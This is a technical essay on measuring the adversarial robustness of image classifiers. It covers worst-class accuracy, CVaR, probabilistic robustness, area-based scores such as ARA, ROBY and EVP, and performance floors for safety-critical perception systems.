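Uniform guessing is the natural baseline for worst-class accuracy because no other rule that ignores the picture does better on its worst class. A constant classifier, for example, scores 0%. Uniform guessing scores 10% on every CIFAR-10 class, and the CIFAR-10 network stayed only just above that on its weakest class.

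Average accuracy measures how well a classifier performs against an attacker who alters images without choosing their class. Pethick and colleagues consider an attacker who also chooses the class, for example by tampering only with stop signs. Worst-class accuracy measures performance against that attacker.

### The same classes tend to be weak

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared the classes across 17 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models, and cars were the strongest in 10. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness comes more from the images than from the training method.

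Their score for a class is based on how far the network's confidence in the right label exceeds its confidence in the next most likely label. They describe it as a certified bound on the perturbation needed to change the label. But the score depends on a temperature, a setting that makes the confidences more or less extreme without changing any label. An extreme temperature would give every correctly labelled picture the maximum score, however easy it was to attack, so the scores are more useful for comparing classes than as proofs of robustness.

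Shah and colleagues also found that more robust models tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes. This is partly to be expected, because the gap is the difference between two scores. If every class doubled its score, the gap would double too, even though every class had improved.

### Giving weak classes more weight

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a hard class if the others improve enough. Pethick and colleagues' method, class focused online learning (CFOL), shows the network more pictures from the classes with the highest losses. It draws class y with probability

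γ/K + (1 − γ)q_y,

where q_y grows as losses on that class accumulate. With γ = ½ and ten classes, every class gets at least 5% of the draws and none gets more than 55%. In effect, the network minimises a half-and-half mixture of the average loss and the loss on the worst class.

The table compares this with ordinary adversarial training. STL-10 is a ten-class set of larger photographs.

| Dataset | Training | Average under PGD | Worst fifth of classes | Worst class |
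|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 51.38% | 24.00% | 23.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | CFOL | 50.14% | 33.00% | 32.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 28.16% | 6.45% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CFOL | 25.19% | 7.70% | 4.00% |
| STL-10 | Ordinary | 36.89% | 9.00% | 5.87% |
| STL-10 | CFOL | 37.55% | 13.88% | 12.25% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst-class score rose by 8.5 points and the average fell by 1.2. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-100, where the average fell by 3 points. On STL-10, both scores rose.

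*WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) adjusts the class weights using losses on a separate validation set. It treats the average loss as one more class, so that training can also favour the average. When Li and Liu manually raised the weight of one weak class from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class accuracy improved greatly with almost no loss in average accuracy. Raising the weight further to 0.25 lowered both.

To compare methods, Li and Liu subtract the relative loss in the average score from the relative gain on the worst class. For CFOL on CIFAR-10, the result is a 36% gain minus a 2% loss, or 0.34. The measure favours methods whose baseline was poor, because a gain of 4 points counts as 100% if the worst class started at 4%. It can't be computed on CIFAR-100, because the baseline there is zero.

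Later papers report smaller losses in average accuracy. *DAFA* (2024) adjusts each class's weight and perturbation budget during training, and raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class by more than 9 points while keeping the average close to its baseline. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports significant gains from at most two more passes through the data, with little or no loss in average accuracy. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports higher worst-class accuracy than WAT, but WAT kept a slightly better average.

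Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, change the labels instead of the weights. A soft label trains the network to put, say, 80% of its confidence on the right class and spread the rest over the others. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, they used 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. Compared with using 80% for all classes, this raised accuracy under PGD on the two weakest classes from 24.2% and 30.9% to 30.2% and 39.1%, while the average barely changed (52.12% to 52.36%). Their full method learns from a teacher network and adjusts the softness for each class during training.

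These results suggest that much of the gap on CIFAR-10 is avoidable, but CIFAR-100 is harder to judge. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), the proposed method and WAT tied for the best worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100. Ties are easy to get there because each class has only 100 test images, so its accuracy is always a whole percentage.

### Is zero worse than guessing?

Suppose a class has a true accuracy of 1% under attack, which is the chance level on CIFAR-100. The probability that the network misclassifies all 100 of its test images is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A score of 0% is therefore weak evidence that the network does worse than guessing on that class.

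A program that guessed uniformly at random on CIFAR-100 would, on average, get every picture wrong in about 37 of the 100 classes. Its measured worst-class accuracy would almost certainly be 0%, although its true accuracy on every class is 1%. Accuracy on the worst fifth of the classes is more informative because it covers 2,000 pictures. Pethick and colleagues' ordinary network scored 6.45% there, well above chance.

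The improvement from 0% to 4% also rests on very few pictures. If two networks were equally good on a class and disagreed on exactly four pictures, with one right and the other wrong each time, the same network would be right on all four one time in eight by chance.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

Choosing the lowest score makes the problem worse, because it tends to pick out a class that scored low partly by chance. Suppose all 100 classes had a true accuracy of 28%. With 100 test pictures each, their measured scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the lowest of them would average about 17%. The test would show an 11-point gap between the average and the worst class even though all the classes were equally accurate.

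Noise can't explain all of Pethick and colleagues' CIFAR-100 result, since a class with a true accuracy of 28% would almost never score zero. Noise affects CIFAR-10 much less, because it has fewer classes and 1,000 test images in each. If all ten classes had a true accuracy of 51%, noise would produce a gap of only about 2.4 points, whereas Pethick and colleagues measured 28.

A confidence interval for worst-class accuracy has to allow for this choice, but only at the upper end. For 95% confidence with K classes:

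1. Compute a lower limit for each class with a 2.5% chance of error, and take the lowest.
2. Compute an upper limit for each class with a 2.5%/K chance of error, and take the lowest.

The lower end is too high only if the limit for the truly worst class is too high, so there is just one class to worry about. The upper end is too low if bad luck pushes any of the K upper limits below the true worst-class accuracy, so the allowed error must be shared among them. Applied to the ordinary networks in the first table, the rule gives:

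| Dataset | Test pictures per class | Worst-class score | 95% interval | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.5% | 21.0% to 27.5% | 10% |
| STL-10 | 800 | 5.9% | 4.5% to 8.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% | 1% |

The STL-10 network did worse than guessing on its weakest class, even though its score there is higher than the zero reported for the weakest class on CIFAR-100. The interval around that zero reaches eight times the chance level, so the CIFAR-100 result is still consistent with guessing. An ordinary interval for a single class with no correct answers would stop at 3.6%, which is too narrow for a class chosen because it scored lowest.

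Another way to remove the bias is to use half of the test pictures to find the weakest class and the other half to measure it. The second score is a fair estimate for that class, though a different class may truly be the weakest. Zhao and colleagues report the worst tenth of the classes on CIFAR-100 because each class has only 100 test pictures. This reduces the noise, but the score will still tend to be too low because the selection favors classes that scored badly by chance.

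These intervals describe one trained network under one attack. In three runs of CFOL on CIFAR-10, the worst-class score averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. This deviation is more than three times the error from the limited number of test pictures, so, as with certified accuracy, a single seed is not enough to compare training methods. Li and Liu's bound on worst-class error also depends on the number of classes, K. If the total number of training pictures is fixed, one term in the bound grows with √K, so that term is about three times as large for 100 classes as for ten.

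### Conditional value at risk

An average can also hide poor performance on groups other than classes. For example, a network may do badly on pictures taken at night, even if nobody has labelled which pictures those are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) covers such cases without needing group labels, by averaging the loss over a stated fraction of the pictures, those with the highest loss.

Suppose ten pictures have losses of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 2 and 6. The CVaR at 20% is the average of the two highest losses, (2 + 6)/2 = 4. The last column of the table shows what happens if the second-highest loss rises from 2 to 6.

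| Measure | Original losses | Second-worst rises to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.88 | 2.68 |
| CVaR at 20% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest loss outside the worst 20% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The mean rises only slightly and the maximum does not change, but the CVaR at 20% rises by half. The last row is the value at risk, which depends on where the tail starts but not on how large the losses in it are.

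CVaR can also be written without sorting the losses. If β is the worst fraction, then

CVaR = min over α of [ α + average of max(loss − α, 0)/β ].

With β = 0.2 and α = 2, only the largest loss exceeds α, by 4, so the average excess over the ten pictures is 0.4. This gives 2 + 0.4/0.2 = 4, as before. This form is useful for training because an optimiser can adjust α and the network's parameters together.

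CVaR is also the highest weighted average that an opponent could produce by reweighting the data within a limit. Each of the ten pictures normally has a weight of 1/10. At 20%, the opponent may raise any weight to as much as 1/2, as long as the weights still add up to 1. The opponent does best by putting half the weight on each of the two worst pictures, which gives 4 again. The result is the mean if the opponent may not raise any weight, and the maximum if they may put all the weight on one picture.

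The CVaR at 20% is an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least 20% of the data, including groups nobody thought to check. If stop signs make up only 5% of the pictures, a developer who wants such a limit for stop signs needs the CVaR at 5%.

Worst-class accuracy fits the same scheme if the opponent reweights whole classes and can put all the weight on one. Pethick and colleagues tested an earlier method that puts a CVaR-style limit on the weight of each class. It raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class only from 23.5% to 24.4%, compared with 32.0% for CFOL. Reweighting individual images regardless of class gave 23.7%.

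When answers are scored only as right or wrong, CVaR gives no information beyond the error rate. If 49% of answers are wrong, for example, the worst 20% are all wrong. CVaR can still be applied to the accuracies of groups, for instance by averaging accuracy over the worst fifth of the classes.

### The case against strict worst-case scoring

The same choice between an average and a maximum applies to the perturbations of a single picture. Robust accuracy uses the maximum, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) argue in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that this can mislead when the perturbations are random.

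Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where different machines add different noise. Suppose the network resists every permitted perturbation on 80% of images, and noise causes an error half the time on the other 20%. Its accuracy under noise is then 90%. Another network might label 95% of noisy images correctly but resist every permitted perturbation on far fewer than 80%. Robust accuracy would rank the first network higher, although the second would misdiagnose half as many patients in a hospital where nobody is attacking it.

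Wang and colleagues also object that robustness learned against attacks often doesn't carry over to new pictures. They cite a CIFAR-10 result by Schmidt and colleagues in which accuracy under attack was 97% on the training pictures and 47% on the test pictures. They offer their own measure, the average loss under random noise, as a complement to worst-case scoring.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count a picture as correct if the network gives it the right label under at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations, where ρ is the tolerance. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause much of the accuracy loss from adversarial training.

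They prove this for two classes that follow bell curves in d dimensions. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks roughly as 1/√d, but at zero tolerance it does not. In the earlier example of two curves centred at −2 and +2, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 lowered the best possible accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1%. If the curves lie along one direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions, 99% of random perturbations within that budget move a picture towards the other class by less than about 0.04, so accuracy at a tolerance of 1% is about 97.5%.

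This makes probabilistic robustness easy to achieve, but it also makes it a very weak standard. In that example, the classifier has to withstand only about a twenty-fifth of the shift an attacker could produce.

### Training for most perturbations

Robey and colleagues' training method uses CVaR within each picture. It draws random perturbations, finds the loss that marks off the worst fraction ρ, and trains the network on the perturbations above it. The value at risk would match the definition exactly, but it is hard to optimise, so they use CVaR as an upper bound on it. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

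| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct at 1% tolerance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and scored highest at a tolerance of 1%. The paper reports that the method beat every other by more than six points, but its lead over DALE in the table is 5.65 points.

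Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that developers have to justify the tolerance they choose, and that no finite sample can settle whether a picture meets it. A tester therefore needs a second parameter for the chance of a wrong verdict, which makes the result hard to interpret. For example, if the tolerance is 1% and a tester draws 100 perturbations and allows one error, a picture with a true failure rate of 2% will pass about 40% of the time. Mu and Lim propose replacing such approximations with exact hypothesis tests.

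### Does adversarial training give this robustness for free?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. They conclude that adversarial training usually produces probabilistic robustness as a by-product, often more of it than methods designed for that purpose, and that those methods offer little protection against attacks.

Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness only on images that the network labels correctly before any noise is added. Robey and colleagues' code also includes mislabeled images, which Zhang and colleagues consider an error because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not usefully robust. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each answer with the true label, so a stable wrong answer already counts as a failure.

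The benchmark leaves out pictures that the classifier mislabels without noise, so its score hides the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would score 100%. The last column of the next table counts the omitted pictures as errors by multiplying the benchmark's figure by clean accuracy. This is approximate, because the classifier may label a few of those pictures correctly once noise is added. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, slightly less than 8/255.

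| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | At 1% tolerance, of correctly labelled pictures | At 1% tolerance, of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors. It scores highest in the benchmark's own column, but over all pictures, training on simple random noise scores more than 4 points higher than AT-PR, and even the undefended network beats PGD training. Random-noise training is also the fastest defence here, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 160 for AT-PR.

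Adversarial training looks better when the noise is stronger than the noise used in training. With random changes of up to 0.12, the PGD network labels about 79.5% of all noisy pictures correctly, against 66.4% for the network trained on uniform noise. A network trained on Gaussian noise does as well as the PGD network, at about 79.6%. Adversarial training therefore does protect against random noise, but it has drawbacks, and someone who faces only random noise can get the same protection with smaller drawbacks by training on Gaussian noise.

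The CVaR network's scores under attack are also suspect. It kept 33.45% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but scored zero under AutoAttack, a pattern typical of gradient masking.

### An attacker looks for the remaining fraction

Attackers don't choose perturbations at random, which is the main reply to the charge that worst-case scoring is too conservative. In Robey and colleagues' own figures, 88.55% of the test pictures passed at a tolerance of 1%, but only 0.71% were classified correctly under a PGD attack, far below the 10% expected from guessing. At least 87.8% of the pictures therefore passed at that tolerance and failed under PGD.

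Even an attacker who can't compute gradients gains from repeated attempts. For 1,000 blind attempts to have less than a 1% chance of producing a success, no more than about one in 100,000 perturbations could be harmful. Establishing that with 95% confidence would require testing about 300,000 random perturbations of a single picture and finding none harmful. Against an attacker who follows gradients, there is no guarantee if even a tiny share of perturbations is harmful.

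The right measure therefore depends on what causes the disturbance. For scanner noise or an imperfect camera, a developer should measure accuracy under realistic noise, and use a per-picture tolerance if occasional errors on every picture are more acceptable than constant errors on a few. For deliberate attacks, the developer should measure robust accuracy, and a proof must cover the whole perturbation set. A road-sign classifier faces both kinds of disturbance, so its developer should measure both kinds of accuracy, with separate figures for stop signs.

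## How can a minimum performance level be built into a robustness score?

Plotting robust accuracy against the permitted perturbation size gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and never rises. If two classifiers' curves cross, the one that is more accurate at small perturbation sizes is less accurate at large ones.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. The "margin" methods push the boundary between classes away from the training images.

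| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin, two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the five at a budget of 1/255. At 8/255 it is the worst of the four defended networks and scores below chance. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two lists of budgets that don't overlap, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier does better at every budget on the first list and the other does better at every budget on the second. Yet 12 of the 22 conference papers they surveyed gave results for a single budget.

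Testing at one budget also encourages developers to tune for it. Training could move the decision boundary just past the tested budget, leaving the classifier weak against larger attacks. Risse and colleagues found a possible sign of this with one of the training methods, whose curves on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST changed slope at about the budget used in training.

The whole curve avoids these problems, but it doesn't rank classifiers whose curves cross. Several scores reduce the curve to one number, and they differ in how they treat poor accuracy.

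### The area above a naive classifier

The accuracy-robustness area (ARA) comes from Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. It is the area between the classifier's curve and the flat line of a naive classifier that ignores the picture. If a(ε) is the accuracy at perturbation size ε, N is the naive accuracy and S is the size at which the curve falls to N, then

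ARA = ∫ from 0 to S of (a(ε) − N) dε.

On balanced data, N is the chance level, so random guessing and always giving the same answer both score zero. If the curve falls in a straight line from clean accuracy A to N, the area above N is a triangle of size ½S(A − N).

Woods and colleagues draw the curve by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each picture. They record zero for pictures that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The accuracy at size ε is the share of pictures that need a perturbation larger than ε.

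The comparison covers two CIFAR-10 networks whose curves cross. Perturbation size here is the Euclidean (ℓ2) length divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, and the table converts this to ordinary ℓ2 length.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 size at which it falls to chance | ARA (original scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 90.9% | about 1.7 | 0.0124 |
| Woods and colleagues' own | 68.4% | about 3.9 | 0.0197 |

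Their own network has an area almost 60% larger, but it is more accurate only for perturbations larger than about 0.72, so the other network does better at the RobustBench budget of 0.5.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide the area under the curve by clean accuracy and by the width of the range tested. Their score measures the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under attack. Without a naive baseline, a constant classifier gets the maximum score of 1, because an attack cannot change its output. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that the score can mislead when two tasks have different chance levels, and that it does not certify robustness.

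### The share of perturbation sizes a classifier can tolerate

Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, start from a minimum acceptable accuracy. The user states a range of plausible alterations, such as blur with a radius of 0 to 2, and the score is

(total length of the part of the range where accuracy is at or above the threshold) / (length of the whole range).

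The score is usually called ROBY, after *ROBY* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021), a tool that computes it for images, sounds and text. Arcaini and colleagues designed it for accidental faults, not attacks. Their main example is a network that detects breast cancer in microscope images. Its clean accuracy was 86.46%, and they set the threshold at 80%. They then retrained the network with altered images added to the training set.

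| Alteration | Score, original network | Score, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 17.07% | 60.97% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.51% | 100% |
| Blur | 63.41% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 87.80% | 97.56% |
| Shifts, rotation and zoom | 100% | 100% |

About 72% of the images in this dataset are benign. If the test images have the same mix, a classifier that always answers "benign" is right about 72% of the time, however the images are altered and however strongly. With an accuracy threshold of 70%, it would get a robustness score of 100% for every alteration while missing every cancer.

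ROBY also depends on the range tested. If accuracy stays acceptable up to a blur radius of 1, the score is 50% when the range ends at 2 and 25% when it ends at 4. Scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same range.

Testing too few levels can also inflate the score. In *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Arcaini and colleagues show an uneven accuracy curve that is above the threshold at all ten evenly spaced levels tested, so the computed score is 100% although the true score is much lower. They address this by testing more levels wherever the curve might cross the threshold. For zoomed pictures of handwritten digits, this took 42 minutes and gave a score of 67.57%, while testing 1,024 levels took about 30 hours and gave 65.85%.

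Worst-case curves are simpler because robust accuracy can't rise as the attack budget grows. They cross the minimum performance level at most once, and a tester can approximate the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

### Expected viable performance

ROBY doesn't measure how far accuracy is above the threshold, and ARA counts accuracy that may be too low to be useful. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas. It gives the example of a program that reads handwriting on mail. If an error rate above 5% costs a business more than the program saves, the business won't use the program, and it doesn't matter whether the rate is 20% or 40%.

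Expected viable performance (EVP) is the area under the curve up to the point where accuracy drops below a threshold τ:

EVP = ∫ from 0 to D of a(ε) dε,

where D is the size at which this happens. It is called "expected" because it is proportional to the average accuracy over perturbation sizes drawn evenly from a wide range, with any accuracy below τ counted as zero.

Suppose classifier A has 60% accuracy up to size 1 and 0% beyond it. Classifier B has 90% up to size 0.5, then 30% up to size 1.5, then 0%. With ten classes, the naive baseline is 10%, so the areas above it are

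A: (0.6 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.5

B: (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 + (0.3 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.6.

With τ = 50%, the EVP is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 for A and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for B. The order changes because a third of B's area above the baseline comes from sizes where B is right only 30% of the time. The table also includes ROBY and two other thresholds.

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARA, baseline 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
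| ROBY, threshold 50%, sizes 0 to 2 | 50% | 25% | A |
| EVP, τ = 20% | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| EVP, τ = 50% | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |
| EVP, τ = 70% | 0 | 0.45 | B |

EVP removes the need to choose a single budget, but the ranking now depends on the choice of τ.

### The default threshold

McCoppin and colleagues say that τ should reflect the costs and benefits of the application. For cases where nobody has worked these out, they suggest a default for C classes:

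τ = 1/C + d√((1/C)(1 − 1/C)).

The first term is the chance level. The square root is the standard deviation of a random guesser's result on one picture, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The number d, known as Cohen's d, sets how many of these standard deviations above chance the classifier must be. McCoppin and colleagues use d = 0.5. For ten classes this gives

τ = 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 25%,

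and for a thousand classes

τ = 0.001 + 0.5 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.001 + 0.0158 ≈ 1.7%.

The same formula gives 75% for two classes, 40% for five and 6% for a hundred. These defaults are a statistical convention and have nothing to do with safety. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that gets 98% of pictures wrong still counts as viable. It has clearly learned something, since it is right about 20 times as often as random guessing, but few people would want to rely on it.

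The formula also assumes that classes are equally common. In the earlier pedestrian example, 95% of the camera crops were empty, so a classifier that always answered "none" had 95% accuracy under any attack, well above the two-class default of τ = 75%. Because its accuracy never drops below τ, its EVP grows without limit as the tester considers larger perturbations.

McCoppin and colleagues note that other measures can replace accuracy when classes are unbalanced or errors have different costs. The share of pedestrians found would be zero for the rule that always answers "none" but 100% for a classifier that always answers "pedestrian", while worst-class accuracy would be zero for both.

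### Stronger training can lower EVP

McCoppin and colleagues computed EVP for publicly available ResNet-50 networks, using PGD attacks under the ℓ2 norm. With τ = 70%, a network trained against perturbations of up to 0.5 had a higher EVP than networks trained against larger ones. Training against larger perturbations reduced accuracy at small perturbation sizes, which counted toward EVP, and improved it at large sizes, where it was still below 70% and so did not count. McCoppin and colleagues say that the same trade would have counted as an improvement under ARA.

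They then varied the threshold for four CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training:

| Threshold τ | Training with the highest EVP |
|---|---|
| Above about 95% | Ordinary |
| 85% to 95% | Adversarial, budget 0.25 |
| Lower | Adversarial, with larger budgets as τ falls |

Having a higher EVP than an ordinary network means little at accuracy thresholds above 95%, because an ordinary network loses accuracy so quickly under attack that its EVP there must be tiny. The lower thresholds in the table are more useful. A developer who needs 90% accuracy should prepare for smaller attacks than one who can accept 50%. The comparison doesn't show how much EVP varies between training seeds, so small differences between networks may not be reliable.

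### Sensitivity near the threshold

A small change in accuracy can greatly change EVP. With τ = 50%, a classifier that keeps 51% accuracy up to size 2 has an EVP of 1.02, while one that keeps 49% has an EVP of zero. On 1,000 test pictures, the sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points, so the two might be equally good. McCoppin and colleagues plan to study "soft" thresholds, which could avoid such jumps by reducing credit gradually. Until then, it makes sense to compute EVP for several values of τ close to the intended one.

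The same jump makes EVP sensitive to weak attacks. All three scores may be too high when the attack misses errors. If PGD leaves 52% of pictures correctly labelled at every size up to 1 and a better attack leaves 48%, ARA with a 10% baseline falls by about a tenth, from 0.42 to 0.38, while EVP at τ = 50% falls from 0.52 to zero.

Sometimes the accuracy curve shows that an attack is weak. Kunhardt and colleagues used the single-step fast gradient sign method, and on some CIFAR-10 networks accuracy rose back towards chance at large perturbation sizes. True robust accuracy can't rise as the allowed perturbation size increases, so a tester can replace each value with the lowest accuracy found at that size or any smaller one. The result is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

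Proofs give a lower bound on EVP. LipNeXt's three certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, given earlier for ℓ2 budgets 36/255 apart, also hold at every smaller budget. With τ = 50%, the network's EVP on the test pictures is therefore at least

(0.817 + 0.686 + 0.558) × 36/255 ≈ 0.29.

McCoppin and colleagues instead join the measured points with straight lines. This gives a reasonable estimate but not a guaranteed minimum, since the true curve may dip below the lines.

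Comparing an attacked curve with a certified one puts the certified classifier at a disadvantage, because an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound. Woods and colleagues report an ARA of 0.0053 on ImageNet, 2.4 times the previous best of 0.0022. They derived the older figure from the results of Cohen and colleagues, apparently from certified accuracies. If so, some of the improvement may only reflect the gap between the two bounds.

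### A score compared with a plain pass mark

A score based on area adds up accuracy across many attack sizes, so high accuracy at one size can make up for failure at another. A classifier with 100% accuracy up to size 0.6 and 0% beyond it has an EVP of 0.60, the same as classifier A. But if the attacker can make changes of size 0.8, A still gets 60% of pictures right, while the other classifier gets none.

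The same problem arises in practice, in milder form. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under each curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical defence that matches the best tested model on every picture. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest score under ℓ∞ attacks ranked third at the usual budget of 8/255, with 66.7% accuracy against the leader's 67.9%. The gap is small for a test on 1,000 pictures, but Scionis and colleagues warn that an area doesn't show where along the curve a model is robust.

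If the attacker's limit on perturbation size is known, only the accuracy at that limit matters for the worst case, because an attacker has no reason to choose a size at random. Averaging accuracy over perturbation sizes makes some sense when nobody knows how large the perturbations will be.

A minimum performance level can be set as a pass mark, such as "at least 70% accuracy under every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5". An attack that lowers accuracy on the test images to 69% proves that the classifier fails, and a certified accuracy of 70% proves that it passes.

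EVP is a poor substitute for this test. A classifier that keeps 70% accuracy up to 0.5 and then drops to zero meets the requirement with an EVP of 0.35. Another that keeps 95% accuracy up to 0.4 and then drops to zero fails, but has a higher EVP of 0.38. To be sure from the score alone that a classifier passes, a tester would have to require an EVP of at least 0.5, which would wrongly reject the first classifier.

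ROBY is closer to a pass mark. For a worst-case curve and a range starting at zero, multiplying the score by the length of the range gives the largest attack size at which the classifier still meets the threshold. For example, a score of 25% on a range from 0 to 2 gives a size of 0.5. Reporting the size itself would be clearer, because readers could compare it with their own attack budget.

A pass mark doesn't measure how much better one passing classifier is than another, or how either performs just beyond the budget. Two classifiers might both keep 75% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, while at 0.6 one keeps 70% and the other only 5%. The full curve shows this difference, which matters if the estimate of the attacker's budget might be slightly too low.

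## Should safety-critical perception systems have to meet a floor under attack?

A perception system turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of what surrounds a machine, such as a car or a robot. The argument that such a system should have to meet a performance floor under attack has four premises:

1. An attacker can choose or alter what the system sees.
2. A single error can cause serious harm.
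3. Good average performance doesn't limit the harm an attacker can cause.
4. A machine should not rely on a part that does worse than its fallback.

If all four are true, a developer should have to show that the system does at least as well as its fallback under every attack the threat model allows. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, appeals to the broader principle that machine learning should be as safe as a toaster, a car's brakes or an aircraft's guidance system.

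Attackers can reach some systems much more easily than others. Anyone with a printer can put a sticker on a stop sign, but altering a scan inside a hospital usually requires access to its computers.

The harm an error causes depends on which classes the system confuses. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) studies errors that hardware faults cause in a traffic-camera classifier. It counts an error as safety-critical if the classifier puts an object in a less vulnerable group, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a car. Attackers can aim for the most harmful errors. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) found that classifiers trained to resist attacks were still vulnerable to attacks designed to raise the expected cost of their errors. A system could meet a floor on overall accuracy and still be vulnerable in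 this way, so it makes sense to set separate limits on the most serious errors.

The premise about averages is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a driver misses one stop sign in 1,000, altered or not. An automated system misses one in 10,000 ordinary signs but nine in ten altered ones. If a is the share of signs that attackers have altered, the system misses fewer signs than the driver when

0.0001(1 − a) + 0.9a < 0.001,

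which means that a is below about 0.1%. If attackers alter fewer than one sign in 1,000, replacing the driver reduces the number of missed signs, and a floor that kept the system off the road would increase it.

The attacker decides where the errors happen. At a junction with an altered sign, the system misses the sign nine times in ten, and one sticker may work on every passing car that runs the same software. More people may also try the attack once they learn it works. A low average error rate is a good reason to use the system where attacks are rare, but it doesn't protect people at the junction an attacker picks.

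### The fallback as the baseline

A car that can't read a sign reliably can slow down, use a map or another sensor, or hand control to a driver, so random guessing is rarely the real alternative to its perception system.

Suppose half the signs on a route are stop signs, and missing one is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If a needless stop counts as one unit of harm, a fallback that stops at every sign causes 0.5 units per sign on average. A classifier that never causes a needless stop but misses a share m of stop signs causes 50m units per sign, so it beats the fallback only if m is below 1%. The floor for recognising stop signs in this example is therefore 99%, far above the 50% that a coin flip would get right.

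The fallback has its own risks. Stopping suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash, and if the car stops whenever an image looks suspicious, an attacker can make it stop. A fair comparison has to include the harm an attacker could cause this way.

A human driver may also react too late. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before the driver could react. At SAE Level 4 and above, the car doesn't rely on a driver to take over, so Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, give attacks on such cars the worst rating for controllability.

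Braking helps only if it starts early enough. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, build a test around this. For a speed of s kilometres per hour, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, they use

stopping distance in metres = sr/3.6 + s²/(250f).

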